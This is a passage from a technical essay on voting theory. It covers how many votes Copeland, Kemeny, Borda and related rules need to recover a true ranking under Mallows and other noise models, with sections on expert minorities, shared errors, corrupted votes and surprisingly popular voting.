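With *p* = 0.6 and a 5 percent risk of any error, four items need 50 × ln 120 votes, which rounds up to 240. Fifty items have 1,225 pairs but need only 506 votes. The table shows how many votes are enough at the same risk.

| Pairwise accuracy | 4 items | 50 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 23,938 | 50,533 | 80,586 |
| 0.55 | 958 | 2,022 | 3,224 |
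| 0.6 | 240 | 506 | 806 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 127 | 202 |

The number of votes needed depends far more on voters' accuracy, *p*, than on the length of the list. At *p* = 0.6, doubling the number of items adds about 70 votes. Halving the distance between *p* and one half quadruples the number of votes needed.

The voters don't have to be equally accurate. Hoeffding's inequality also holds if *p* is the voters' average accuracy on the pair. Suppose two thirds of the voters have an accuracy of 0.65 and the rest guess. The average is 0.6, so 240 votes (160 from informed voters and 80 from guessers) still suffice for four items. If the organiser could tell the two groups apart, 107 informed voters alone would be enough.

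### Why neighbours are the hardest pairs

The calculation so far assumes the same accuracy for every pair. In the Mallows model, accuracy is *p* only for neighbours in the true ranking and higher for all other pairs.

To prove this, Caragiannis and colleagues take a pair with A above B in the true ranking and match each vote that puts A above B with the vote that results from swapping the two. The swap adds at least one wrong pair, so the second vote is at most φ = (1 − *p*)/*p* times as probable as the first. Summed over all the matched votes, the probability of getting the pair wrong is at most φ times the probability of getting it right. These two probabilities add up to 1, so the accuracy is at least 1/(1 + φ), which equals *p*.

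If A and B are neighbours in the true ranking, the exchange adds exactly one wrong pair. Any third item belongs above both or below both, so the exchange only moves errors involving that item from A to B or from B to A. In the example with four countries, the true ranking is Russia, Vietnam, United Kingdom, Kenya. The vote "Vietnam, Russia, Kenya, United Kingdom" has two wrong pairs. Exchanging Vietnam and the United Kingdom, which are neighbours in the true ranking, raises this to three. By contrast, exchanging Russia and Kenya in a perfect vote creates five wrong pairs.

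Distant pairs are much easier to rank correctly, so nearly all the risk of error comes from the *m* − 1 pairs of neighbours. Using each pair's own accuracy in the bound lowers the number of votes required at *p* = 0.6 from 240 to 205 for four items, and from 506 to 345 for fifty. These figures are still cautious, since a calculation with binomial probabilities instead of the exponential bound gives about 110 votes for four items.

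The exponent in Caragiannis and colleagues' proof is four times too large, so the vote counts it gives are too low. For four items at *p* = 0.6, their formula gives 73 votes for a 5 percent risk that at least one majority is wrong, but the actual risk with 73 votes is about one in eight. The error changes only a constant factor, so it does not affect their theorems about how the number of votes grows.

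### Rules that follow the majorities

These vote counts apply to any pairwise-majority consistent rule. Caragiannis and colleagues introduced this class and showed that it includes Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs, Copeland and Schulze. Under the Mallows model, the number of votes each of these rules needs grows no faster than ln(*m*/ε).

They also proved that no voting rule can improve on this rate, because some rankings are too similar to tell apart with few votes. For any true ranking, *m* − 1 others differ from it by swapping one pair of neighbours. Switching from the true ranking to one of these changes the number of wrong pairs in each vote by only one, so any set of *n* votes is at least φ^*n* times as probable under the true ranking as under the other one. A rule that is right at least 95 percent of the time whichever ranking is true must return each of these other rankings at least 95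 percent of the time when it is true. It will therefore sometimes return them when they are false, and more often if *n* is small. At *p* = 0.6, this argument gives a minimum of 10 votes for four items and 17 for fifty. These minimums are far below the 205 and 345 votes known to suffice, but both sets of numbers grow with the logarithm of *m*.

Plurality, which ranks items by how many voters put them first, does much worse. Under the Mallows model, each item is φ times as likely to come first in a vote as the item just above it in the true ranking. With fifty items and *p* = 0.6, the last item comes first in about one vote in 1.3 billion. Plurality can't order the last two items until at least one of them has received a first-place vote, and it needs more than 100 million votes to return the whole true ranking three times out of four. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, in general, the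 number of votes plurality needs grows at least as fast as (1/φ)^*m*.

Borda uses every position in the vote, and a number of votes proportional to *m*² ln(*m*/ε) is provably enough for it. This is an upper bound on the number needed, so it doesn't show that Borda needs more votes than Copeland.

Maximin, which scores each item by its worst tally against any other, is also outside the class, and this becomes a serious problem on a long list. With fifty items and *p* = 0.6, 500 votes are more than enough for Copeland. But most items in the bottom half never rank above the best item in any of those votes, so their worst tally is zero and maximin leaves them tied.

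Rules that use positions can disagree with the majorities in a more basic way. Caragiannis and colleagues say that one item position-dominates another if, for every *k* short of the full list, more voters place it among their top *k*. They define a second class of rules, which must return the ranking that these comparisons produce whenever they produce a complete one. Borda, plurality and all other rules that award points by position belong to it. An example with eleven votes shows that no rule can belong to both classes:

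- Four voters rank A, B, C.
- Two voters rank B, A, C.
- Three voters rank B, C, A.
- Two voters rank C, A, B.

A beats both B and C by 6 votes to 5, and B beats C by 9 to 2, so the pairwise majorities rank them A, B, C. But B has five first places, A has four and C has two, and B is in the top two of nine votes, A of eight and C of five. Position dominance therefore ranks them B, A, C. Such conflicts become rare with enough votes from the Mallows model, because both classes of rules converge on the true ranking.

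### Kemeny needs the fewest votes

Under the Mallows model, Kemeny is a maximum likelihood estimator, meaning that it returns the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, if Kemeny breaks ties at random, no other rule needs fewer votes to reach a given accuracy under this model.

They first suppose that every ranking is equally likely to be the true one. For any set of votes, a rule is then most likely to be right if it returns the ranking that makes those votes most probable, as Kemeny does. No rule can therefore be right more often than Kemeny on average over all true rankings. Kemeny also treats all items alike, so its accuracy is the same whichever ranking is true, and its worst case equals its average. No other rule can have a better worst case than Kemeny, because its worst case is no better than its own average, which is no better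 than Kemeny's.

The second step can fail for other noise models. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with three possible truths and four possible observations. One of the truths never makes an observation more probable than both of the others do, so the maximum likelihood estimator never returns that truth and is always wrong when it holds. A different rule is right at least a fifth of the time whichever truth holds.

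Copeland is less accurate than Kemeny because it ignores the margins, but the gap shrinks quickly as votes accumulate. When all the majorities are correct, both rules return the true ranking. With four items, *p* = 0.6 and 240 votes, the probability that some majority is wrong or tied is about 0.3 percent, so no rule can be more than about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Copeland.

The loss can also be small when there are very few votes. With three voters and three items, the majorities form a cycle only if the votes match one of two patterns. All the margins are then 1, so even Kemeny has a three-way tie. At *p* = 0.6, Kemeny's advantage over Copeland is about 0.15 percentage points. Kemeny helps most when there are enough items for cycles to be common, and enough votes for the margins to be informative but not enough to make every majority correct.

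### Why no noise model fits Copeland

Kemeny is the best rule for one noise model. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, first presented in 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) showed that Copeland is not the best rule for any model in which votes are independent and all follow the same distribution.

The test compares a rule's results for two groups of voters with its result for the pooled votes. If votes are independent, the probability of all the votes is the product of the probabilities of each group's votes, so a ranking that makes each group's votes most probable also makes the combined votes most probable. A rule that returns the same ranking for both groups but a different one when they are pooled therefore can't be a maximum likelihood estimator.

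Copeland fails this test. Suppose that the first group has four votes:

- A, B, C, D
- B, A, C, D
- A, C, D, B
- D, B, A, C

The second group has two votes:

- A, C, B, D
- B, A, D, C

In both groups, the wins minus losses are 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D, so Copeland returns A, B, C, D. When all six votes are pooled, A and B tie with each other and both beat C and D, so they share first place with a score of 2. A maximum likelihood estimator that returned only A, B, C, D for each group would also return only that ranking for the pooled votes. Always breaking the tie in favour of A doesn't fix this, because swapping A and B in all six votes makes both groups give B, A, C, D, while the tie-break still puts A ahead of B in the pooled ranking.

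The failure comes from how Copeland combines votes. A maximum likelihood estimator multiplies the probabilities of the votes under each possible answer. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the estimator in effect adds up the points each answer gets from each vote and returns the answer with the most points. Pivato proves that a voting rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator only if it works this way and its points meet a technical balance condition. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove a similar result for rules that return rankings and treat all items alike. Kemeny works this way, since a ranking gets one point from each vote for every pair of items that both put in the same order. Copeland also begins by adding up votes, but it converts each pair's total into a win, a loss or a tie before combining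 the pairs, so a larger majority for the winner of a pair doesn't change the scores.

This result requires votes to be independent. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that without independence, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some model. The model only has to give zero probability to every set of votes for which the rule would return a wrong answer, so it doesn't help explain how people make mistakes.

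Conitzer and Sandholm regard rules that pass their test as more natural when the purpose of voting is to combine information. Caragiannis and colleagues consider the requirement too strict, because each noise model has only one maximum likelihood estimator and nobody knows exactly which model real voters follow. The second view is more useful for choosing a baseline. Copeland's failure in the example depends on tied pairs. If both groups have an odd number of voters and Copeland returns the same tie-free ranking for each, the majorities in both groups agree with that ranking on every pair. Pooling the votes preserves these majorities, so Copeland returns the same ranking again. The theorem shows that Copeland is not the ideal rule for any simple model of independent voters, but it does not measure how much accuracy Copeland loses.

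### The best item and the best ranking

Sometimes the organiser wants to know only which item is best. Young describes Condorcet's aim as choosing the alternative most likely to be best. In the 81-voter example with Peter and Paul, Borda's choice was a better estimate than the Condorcet winner only when voters were barely better than chance. With the eleven votes above, Borda's choice is the better estimate even at *p* = 0.6.

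A is the Condorcet winner of those votes, but B has the highest Borda score, with 14 points to A's 12 and C's 7. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand and the votes follow the Mallows model, each ranking's probability depends on how many times it disagrees with the votes.

| Ranking | Disagreements with the votes | Probability at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 44.7% |
| B, A, C | 13 | 29.8% |
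| B, C, A | 14 | 19.9% |
| A, C, B | 19 | 2.6% |
| C, A, B | 20 | 1.7% |
| C, B, A | 21 | 1.2% |

Both Copeland and Kemeny return A, B, C, the most probable ranking. But B is more likely than A to be the best item, because B is first in two fairly probable rankings and A in only one. Adding up the rows gives B a 49.7 percent chance of being best and A a 47.4 percent chance. A is the better choice only when *p* is above about 0.61.

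Borda's advantage is easiest to understand when *p* is very close to one half. Each additional disagreement then reduces a ranking's probability by almost the same small amount. To find the probability that B is best, we add up the probabilities of all the rankings with B on top. The other items appear in every possible order below B, so the votes on pairs that don't include B cancel out. Only B's tallies against the other items remain, and their sum is B's Borda score.

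Pivato gives a noise model under which the Borda winner is the maximum likelihood estimate of the best item at any accuracy, and notes that this model is equivalent to one Young proposed. Each voter compares the best item with every other item, gets each comparison right with probability *p*, and orders the remaining items at random. Each item ranked above the best one multiplies the vote's probability by φ, so the most probable best item is the one with the fewest items above it across all votes. The model suits tasks in which one answer stands out and the others are equally bad. Because it treats the order of the others as random, it gives no reason to use Borda for a complete ranking.

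With many votes from the Mallows model, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are both almost certain to be the true best item. The choice between Copeland and Borda matters when votes are few and noisy, so a study that scores only the top item under these conditions should include both.

### When majorities mislead

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, with enough votes, every pairwise-majority consistent rule finds the true ranking under any noise model in which a vote becomes less probable as its number of wrong pairs increases. The probability doesn't have to fall by a constant factor with each additional wrong pair, as it does in the Mallows model. The result also holds if a vote's error is measured by the total or the largest distance of items from their correct positions.

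They also show that a measure of error works exactly when, for every distance and every pair of items, at least half of the rankings within that distance of the true ranking have the pair in the correct order. If a measure fails this condition, there is a noise model in which more accurate votes are always more probable but some pairwise majority is wrong.

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, in *Modal Ranking*, give an example. With the items renamed, the true ranking is A, B, C, and a large crowd votes as follows:

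- Four ninths rank A, B, C.
- Three ninths rank B, A, C.
- Two ninths rank B, C, A.

The true ranking is the most common vote, but five ninths of the voters put B above A. Seven ninths put A above C, and everyone puts B above C. The majorities therefore form the order B, A, C, which Copeland, Kemeny and every other pairwise-majority consistent rule return. More votes make this wrong result more certain. Maximin also puts B first. Every voter who makes a mistake puts B above A, so fewer than half of the voters order that pair correctly, even though no wrong ranking is as common as the correct one.

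The modal ranking rule, proposed for such cases, returns the most frequent vote. It finds the true ranking in this example. Within a broad family that includes most well-known voting rules, it is provably the only rule that finds the true ranking given enough votes, whatever measure of error the noise model uses, as long as votes closer to the truth are more probable.

This robustness requires so many votes that the modal ranking rule is practical only for very short lists and very large groups of voters. The rule counts identical rankings and ignores everything that different rankings have in common. Under the Mallows model with *p* = 0.6, it needs about 570 votes on four items for a 5 percent risk of error, compared with about 110 for pairwise majorities. With ten items there are 3.6 million possible rankings, and the true one appears in about one vote in 4,200. The modal ranking rule then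 needs roughly 400,000 votes, while 260 are enough for Copeland.

An organiser who doesn't know the noise model could try to use the votes to choose a rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose splitting the voters at random into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both groups, and choosing the rule whose two results differ least. In tests on votes from known statistical models, their method picked the maximum likelihood estimator when it could. But consistent results can still be wrong. If a large crowd votes as in the example above, Copeland will return B, A, C for both groups and the modal ranking rule will return A, B, C for both, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the correct rule.

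A small share of misleading votes can also greatly increase the number of votes needed. Suppose voters have an accuracy of 0.6 on every pair, but each vote has a 10 percent chance of coming from someone who submits the true ranking in reverse. Accuracy falls to 0.54, and the number of votes that suffices for four items rises from 240 to 1,497. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) points to estimators that, unlike maximum likelihood, provably tolerate arbitrary corruption of a fixed share of the data. Pairwise majorities also tolerate some corruption, but how much depends on the honest voters' accuracy. If the chance of a reversed vote rises to one in six in this example, accuracy falls to exactly one half, and adding votes will not reliably recover the true ranking.

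## When informed voters are the minority

A majority can be right even if most voters know nothing about the question. Votes from people who guess tend to cancel out, which leaves the decision to the informed voters. But if the uninformed voters lean towards the same wrong answer, their votes add up, and a small group of informed voters can't outweigh them. Copeland succeeds only in the first case, though writers on crowds often describe both as "experts in the minority".

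### Guessing and shared error

Suppose that a share *q* of the voters are informed and order a given pair correctly with probability *a*, while the others do so with probability *b*. A voter picked at random then orders the pair correctly with probability

*s* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

With enough independent voters, the majority is right if *s* is above one half and wrong if *s* is below it. If the uninformed voters guess, *b* is one half, and any share of informed voters above zero is eventually enough. If *b* is below one half, the majority is right only when

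*q* > (½ − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

The table applies this to four items with *a* = 0.9. It allows a 5 percent risk that at least one majority is wrong and uses the same bound as the earlier vote counts.

| Informed voters | Accuracy of the others | Share of correct votes on a pair | Votes that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0.90 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1,497 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.504 | 149,610 |
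| 30% | 0.4 | 0.55 | 958 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.50 | no number |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.45 | no number |

Guessers increase the number of votes a crowd needs. In the second row, about 150 of the 1,497 voters are informed, although 15 informed voters would be enough on their own. Dividing the informed share by ten multiplies the required number of votes by a hundred, but adding more votes still solves the problem.

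In the last row, more votes make the result worse. A single voter orders the pair correctly 45 percent of the time. A majority vote is correct 37 percent of the time with 11 voters, about 16 percent with 101, and less than 0.1 percent with 1,001. The uninformed voters are only slightly worse than a coin toss, but the informed share would have to exceed 20 percent to compensate for them.

Both *a* and *b* can differ from pair to pair, so the same crowd can be above the threshold for one pair and below it for another. Voters who overestimate the United Kingdom's population may wrongly rank it above Vietnam but still correctly rank Russia above Kenya. As such a crowd grows, the majorities that Copeland counts settle into a mix of correct and incorrect ones.

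### When every group leans towards the truth

Much of the recent discussion of expert minorities comes from research on surprisingly popular voting, a method that also asks voters to predict other people's answers. Hosseini and colleagues model such crowds with a concentric mixture of Mallows models, in which experts and non-experts have different dispersions but the same true ranking at the centre. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, extend this to any number of groups. If group *g* makes up a share *p_g* of the voters and has dispersion φ_*g*, a vote with *d* wrong pairs has probability

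Pr(vote) = Σ *p_g* φ_*g*^*d* / *Z*(φ_*g*),

where the sum runs over the groups and *Z*(φ_*g*) makes each group's probabilities add up to 1.

In a Mallows model, a voter correctly orders two alternatives that are adjacent in the true ranking with probability 1/(1 + φ), and is more accurate on all other pairs. If every group's φ is below 1, each group's accuracy is above one half on every pair, and so is the average across groups. Copeland therefore converges to the true ranking even if few or none of the voters are experts.

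The number of votes needed can be large. Hosseini and colleagues simulate voters with φ drawn from distributions that average 0.15 for experts and 0.9 for non-experts. At those averages, with four items and a 5 percent risk, 651 votes are enough if 10 percent of voters are experts, 2,705 if 1 percent are, and 3,457 if none are.

The same conclusion holds for the second model in the *Concentric Rank-Order Models* paper, a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. In a Plackett–Luce model, a voter fills the ranking from the top, picking each next item with probability proportional to its strength. An item with strength *x* ranks above one with strength *y* with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Within each group, strengths must never increase going down the true ranking, so no group is more likely to order a pair incorrectly than correctly. If, for each pair, at least one group gives the two items different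 strengths, every majority is eventually correct as the number of voters grows.

This contradicts the introduction to *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, where Hosseini and colleagues write that when experts are in the minority, combining opinions "(regardless of the aggregation method) cannot recover the truth". The concern is justified for the crowds described in the paper's preceding sentence, in which most people have less than a 50 percent chance of being right. But a shortage of experts doesn't imply that the truth can't be recovered. The paper's discussion of its theorem assumes that the non-experts' φ is below 1, which is the condition under which pairwise majorities work.

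The later simulations also count against the claim. In the *Concentric Rank-Order Models* paper, Hosseini and colleagues generated 500 votes from three groups, with experts making up 1 percent of the population. Copeland's average distance from the true ranking fell as they added votes. It fell faster under surprisingly popular voting, so using voters' predictions reduced the number of votes needed.

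The result changes if some group's φ is above 1, because such voters lean towards the reverse of the true ranking. For simulated non-experts, Hosseini and colleagues give a normal distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts about 40 percent of its weight above 1. Unless the program cuts the distribution off at 1, the simulated data can therefore include crowds that share an error as well as merely noisy ones.

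Suppose, for example, that the non-experts have φ = 1.3 and the experts φ = 0.15. Experts must then make up more than 15 percent of the crowd for the majority to order neighbouring items correctly. For the top and bottom of four items, they must exceed 23 percent, because the non-experts lean more strongly towards the wrong order on distant pairs. If the true order is A, B, C, D and 20 percent of voters are experts, then even with unlimited voters D beats A by 52 percent to 48, while the other majorities are correct. Copeland ties A with B and C with D, and random tie-breaking leaves one wrong pair on average. Kemeny overrules D's win and returns the true ranking, because that ranking contradicts fewer of the voters' pairwise preferences than any other.

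Random guessing and shared error can put votes at the same average distance from the truth, so measuring that distance is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose two crowds rank Russia, Vietnam, the United Kingdom and Kenya by population, and 10 percent of voters in each crowd know the correct order. In the first crowd, the other voters rank at random and get three of the six pairs wrong on average. In the second, the others all submit Vietnam, United Kingdom, Kenya, Russia, which also has three wrong pairs. The combined ranking is correct for the first crowd if it is large enough, but always puts Russia last for the second.

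Hosseini and colleagues fitted a concentric mixture to real votes and estimated that fewer than 20 percent of their participants were experts. Their calculation uses each vote's distance from the true ranking and assumes that distances in both groups follow a bell curve centred on zero. A group that shares an error would therefore appear to have a high dispersion. The fit shows that many participants were inaccurate, but not whether their errors cancel.

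### Two worlds with the same votes

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate a misinformed majority with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes, perhaps because Philadelphia is the state's largest and best-known city. According to RetailWire, John McCoy, who helped develop the surprisingly popular method, said only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly. If 101 independent voters each had a one-third chance of being right, the chance of a correct majority would be less than one in 3,000.

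Now suppose an organiser doesn't know the answer and sees that 60 percent of a very large crowd said yes. At least two worlds could have produced this result:

- **Philadelphia is the capital.** A quarter of the voters are informed and have an accuracy of 0.9. The rest guess. The share of correct answers is 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.6, so 60 percent say yes.
- **Harrisburg is the capital.** A quarter of the voters are again informed and have an accuracy of 0.9. The rest rely on Philadelphia's size and are right only 23 percent of the time. The share of correct answers is 0.225 + 0.175 = 0.4, so 60 percent again say yes.

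A vote-only rule receives the same votes in both worlds, so it returns "yes" with the same probability in both. If that probability is *r*, the rule is right with probability *r* in the first world and 1 − *r* in the second, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss. Adding voters doesn't help, and neither does knowing the share of informed voters, because it is the same in both worlds.

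The argument also applies to rankings. If most of a crowd ranks the United Kingdom above Vietnam by population, the votes alone don't show whether the United Kingdom has more people or just more press coverage. Any rule that uses only the votes, including Copeland, Kemeny and Borda, gives the same ranking in both cases.

A rule can avoid this problem only with an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. The Mallows model with φ below 1 excludes the second world by making votes more likely the closer they are to the true ranking. The modal ranking rule instead assumes that the true ranking is the most common vote. When a question has two answers, the most common vote is the majority's choice, so this rule also fails on the Philadelphia question.

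An organiser who knew how the crowd behaves could do without such an assumption. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. An organiser who knew both figures and saw 60 percent vote yes could correctly conclude that Philadelphia is not the capital. The votes supply only one of the figures, so the surprisingly popular method uses voters' predictions to make up for the missing information.

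Asking voters how confident they are is a weaker remedy. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) argue in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that adjusting for confidence does not reliably solve the problem. Someone who infers from Philadelphia's size that it is the capital of Pennsylvania can be as confident as someone who has learned that the capital is Harrisburg.

### Copying and common sources

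The analysis so far treats voters' mistakes as independent, given the question and the voters' level of knowledge. Voters who copy one another or rely on the same source provide less information than their number suggests.

If every two voters' answers on a pair have correlation ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 voters are worth about 91 independent ones. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so an unlimited crowd with this correlation is worth no more than 100 independent voters.

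A common source can also decide the outcome by itself. Suppose that 20 percent of voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, which is right 80 percent of the time, while the others judge independently with an accuracy of 0.6. Voters are then right 64 percent of the time on average. In a large crowd, 68 percent vote correctly when the newspaper is right, but only 48 percent do when it is wrong. Adding more voters therefore cannot make the majority more reliable than the newspaper. With independent voters of this accuracy, the newspaper decides the outcome in a large crowd whenever more than one sixth of the voters copy it.

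Other kinds of dependence are much less harmful. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) studies voters who form their opinions by talking to each other. Each item has a true quality, and each conversation between two connected voters gives a noisy estimate of every item's quality. The estimates are independent across conversations and correct on average. Each voter ranks the items by a weighted average of the estimates from their conversations. Two voters who have talked both use the estimates from that conversation, so their votes are correlated.

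Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with enough voters, every pairwise-majority consistent rule returns the true ranking on any network, provided that no voter gives too much weight to a single conversation. These rules work without information about who talked to whom. A voter with few contacts depends on only a few others, while one with many contacts may be correlated with a large part of the crowd but has averaged so many independent estimates that they are very likely to be right.

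If all the estimates in this model are equally noisy, Copeland, Borda and the modal ranking rule all find the true ranking. When the amount of noise can vary, the modal ranking rule and many rules based on positions can fail, but Copeland and all other pairwise-majority consistent rules still succeed. This is because the difference between two estimates is distributed symmetrically around the true difference in quality, so the better item is more likely to get the higher estimate, whatever the amount of noise.

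The result does not cover the newspaper example. Each conversation in this model involves exactly two voters, so no single piece of misinformation can reach thousands of people. The model also assumes that the estimates are correct on average, which rules out shared error. The theorem shows that social contact alone need not spoil a majority, but it does not show that a majority can withstand a widely shared mistake.

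### Deliberately corrupted votes

Some voters may try to manipulate the result. Liu and Moitra, in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, assume an adversary who can see all the honest votes and replace a share ε of them with anything. If honest voters order a pair correctly with probability *s*, the adversary does the most damage by replacing correct votes with incorrect ones. In a large crowd, the majority still orders the pair correctly if *s* − ε is above one half.

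With an accuracy of 0.6, the majority therefore remains correct even if almost 10 percent of the votes are corrupted. This limit is lower than the one sixth in the earlier example with reversed votes, because there the corrupted votes replaced honest ones at random. Under the Mallows model, the limit for neighbouring items is (1 − φ)/(2(1 + φ)). Liu and Moitra use a rougher condition, 1 − φ > ε, and call this case trivial because a plain majority already works.

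A small attack can defeat Copeland on a long list when voters are very noisy. Take 100 items and φ = 0.99, so that honest voters order neighbours correctly only 50.25 percent of the time. Suppose an attacker replaces 0.6 percent of the votes, picked at random, with the true ranking after swapping the first item with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The share of votes that order each of these 50 pairs correctly falls to 49.95 percent. Even with unlimited honest voters, Copeland returns the attacker's ranking, with 50 wrong pairs.

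The complete votes contain evidence of this attack that the pairwise tallies miss, because the tallies count the swaps on each pair but don't record which voters made them. Under the Mallows model, whether an honest voter swaps the first two items is independent of whether they swap the next two. An honest vote therefore contains about 25 of the 50 swaps, very rarely fewer than 14 or more than 36, and is extremely unlikely to contain all 50.

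Liu and Moitra prove that if a method is given each voter's order of only a fixed number of items, corrupted votes can force an error that grows at least in proportion to ε√*m*, where *m* is the total number of items. They measure error as the square root of the sum of each item's squared distance from its correct position. In the attack above, every item is one place out, so the error is √100 = 10. The limit matters when an organiser splits a long list into short questions and each voter answers just one.

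Their proof compares the true ranking with the same ranking after all the neighbouring swaps. On any few items, votes centred on the two rankings look so similar that a small amount of corruption can hide the difference, but the small differences add up across complete rankings. The theorem does not directly cover rules like Copeland, which can receive complete votes but reduce them to pairwise comparisons. Liu and Moitra write only that it "suggests" the same limit for such rules. The example with 100 items shows that Copeland is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

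Liu and Moitra also give an algorithm that uses complete rankings and whose error does not grow with the number of items, as long as fewer than 10 percent of the votes are corrupt. It assumes that the honest votes follow a Mallows model centred on the truth, so it does not correct errors that honest voters share. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the proof requires (*m*/ε)² votes, or nearly 300 million for 100 items and 0.6 percent corruption. For a short list and reasonably accurate voters, checking that each participant votes only once is likely to help more than using this algorithm.

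### Large majorities and persistent cycles

If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a wide margin is strong evidence that the majority is right. For example, if each voter orders a pair correctly with probability 0.6 and both orders are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a 700–300 majority is right are about 10⁷⁰ to 1.

Suppose voters have an accuracy of 0.7 on nine tenths of the pairs and 0.3 on the rest. A large crowd will produce a majority of about 70 percent on every pair, and one majority in ten will be wrong. The odds that a particular majority is right are 9 to 1, whether the crowd has a thousand voters or a million. A confidence interval around the 70 percent measures uncertainty about how the wider population would vote, not about whether the population is right.

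Rules that use margins can therefore do worse than Copeland when voters share an error. Suppose the true ranking is A > B > C. Majorities of 60 percent correctly rank A above B and B above C, but 70 percent of voters wrongly rank C above A. Kemeny keeps the 70 percent majority and overrules one of the correct ones, producing a tie between B > C > A and C > A > B, each with two wrong pairs. Copeland ties all three candidates, and breaking that tie at random leaves 1.5 wrong pairs on average.

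A cycle like this one also shows that at least one of its majorities is wrong, because no ranking agrees with all of them. With independent voters, chance typically moves a margin by no more than about √*n* votes, or 32 votes for a crowd of 1,000. If every margin in the cycle is several times larger, the cycle is unlikely to be due to chance, and voters probably share an error on at least one pair. Majorities that form no cycle can still be wrong. In the example with Vietnam and the United Kingdom, they formed a single order despite the mistake.

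### Checking the crowd against known answers

The most direct way to detect shared error is to include pairs whose correct order the organiser already knows. The organiser then calculates the share of voters who order each pair correctly. With 100 independent voters, this share is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

The results should be examined pair by pair, because average accuracy can hide pairs that most voters get wrong. If voters have an accuracy of 0.7 on 80 percent of the pairs and 0.2 on the other 20 percent, their average is 0.6, but the majority will be wrong on that 20 percent however many people vote. The earlier table's figure of 240 votes for four items does not apply here, because it requires independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 on every pair.

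The number of check pairs therefore matters more than the number of voters once each pair has a reasonably clear majority. A thousand answers about Philadelphia are weak evidence of how the crowd would judge other states. If the majority is right on all of 30 randomly chosen check pairs, it could still be wrong on up to 9.5 percent of similar pairs, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 check pairs, the limit falls to 4.9 percent.

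These limits assume that the check pairs are independent. Pairs that share an item often aren't, since voters who overestimate the United Kingdom may misplace it against several other countries. Using each item in only one check pair is safer. A four-item question has six pairs, but at most two can be used without sharing an item, so 30 pairs require 15 such questions with different items.

The check questions must also resemble the real ones. Risk Frontiers reports that every question in Prelec and colleagues' survey on state capitals named the state's most populous city. Guessing that the largest city is the capital gives the right answer for Boston, Massachusetts, but the wrong one for Philadelphia, Pennsylvania. Check questions drawn only from states like Massachusetts would make the crowd look excellent and miss its error on Philadelphia.

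This risk is greatest when the organiser tests a crowd on well-known facts and then asks it to judge obscure ones. Hosseini and colleagues raise a related objection to estimating each worker's error rate from earlier tasks, which doesn't work when error rates change between tasks. If possible, the organiser should draw the check pairs at random from the same list as the real questions and look up their true order afterwards. This takes minutes for country populations, but for paintings it may mean using recently sold works and keeping the prices from the voters.

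## Using more than the votes: predictions and voter weights

If check questions show that a crowd shares an error, collecting more votes will not correct it, but the organiser can collect other information. Surprisingly popular (SP) voting also asks each voter for a prediction report, an estimate of how the other voters will answer. Accuracy weighting gives more influence to voters who are more often right. Either method can give the correct answer when most voters are wrong, but only under assumptions that a real crowd may not meet.

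### How a minority answer can win

For a question with two possible answers, Prelec and colleagues pick the one that gets more votes than voters predicted. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with two items, *a* and *b*. Before seeing any evidence, every voter thinks there is a 40 percent chance that *a* ranks above *b*. Each voter then gets a private clue and votes for the order it points to. If *a* really ranks above *b*, 40 percent of the clues point to that order, and if *b* ranks above *a*, 30 percent of them still point to *a* above *b*. Voters know these figures but not the true order, and the organiser knows neither.

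Suppose that *a* ranks above *b*. In a large crowd, 40 percent of voters say so and 60 percent say the opposite, so the majority is wrong. Voters use Bayes' rule to update their belief that *a* ranks above *b*:

- Those who vote for *a* believe it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.471.
- Those who vote for *b* believe it with probability 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.364.

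To predict the share of votes for *a*, they average the two possible shares, 40 and 30 percent, using these beliefs as weights:

- Those who vote for *a* predict 0.471 × 0.4 + 0.529 × 0.3 = 0.347.
- Those who vote for *b* predict 0.364 × 0.4 + 0.636 × 0.3 = 0.336.

The average prediction is 0.4 × 0.347 + 0.6 × 0.336 = 0.341. Since *a* gets 40 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 34 percent, SP voting correctly ranks it above *b*. The published calculation swaps 0.364 and 0.636, but its predictions are right.

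Even the voters for *a* think *b* is more likely to rank higher, because they give *a* only a 47 percent chance. They vote for *a* because their clue pointed to it, even though their best guess is *b*. The wording of the question matters because, if the organiser asked for best guesses, everyone would choose *b* and there would be no minority for the method to find.

### Why predictions fall short of the correct answer's votes

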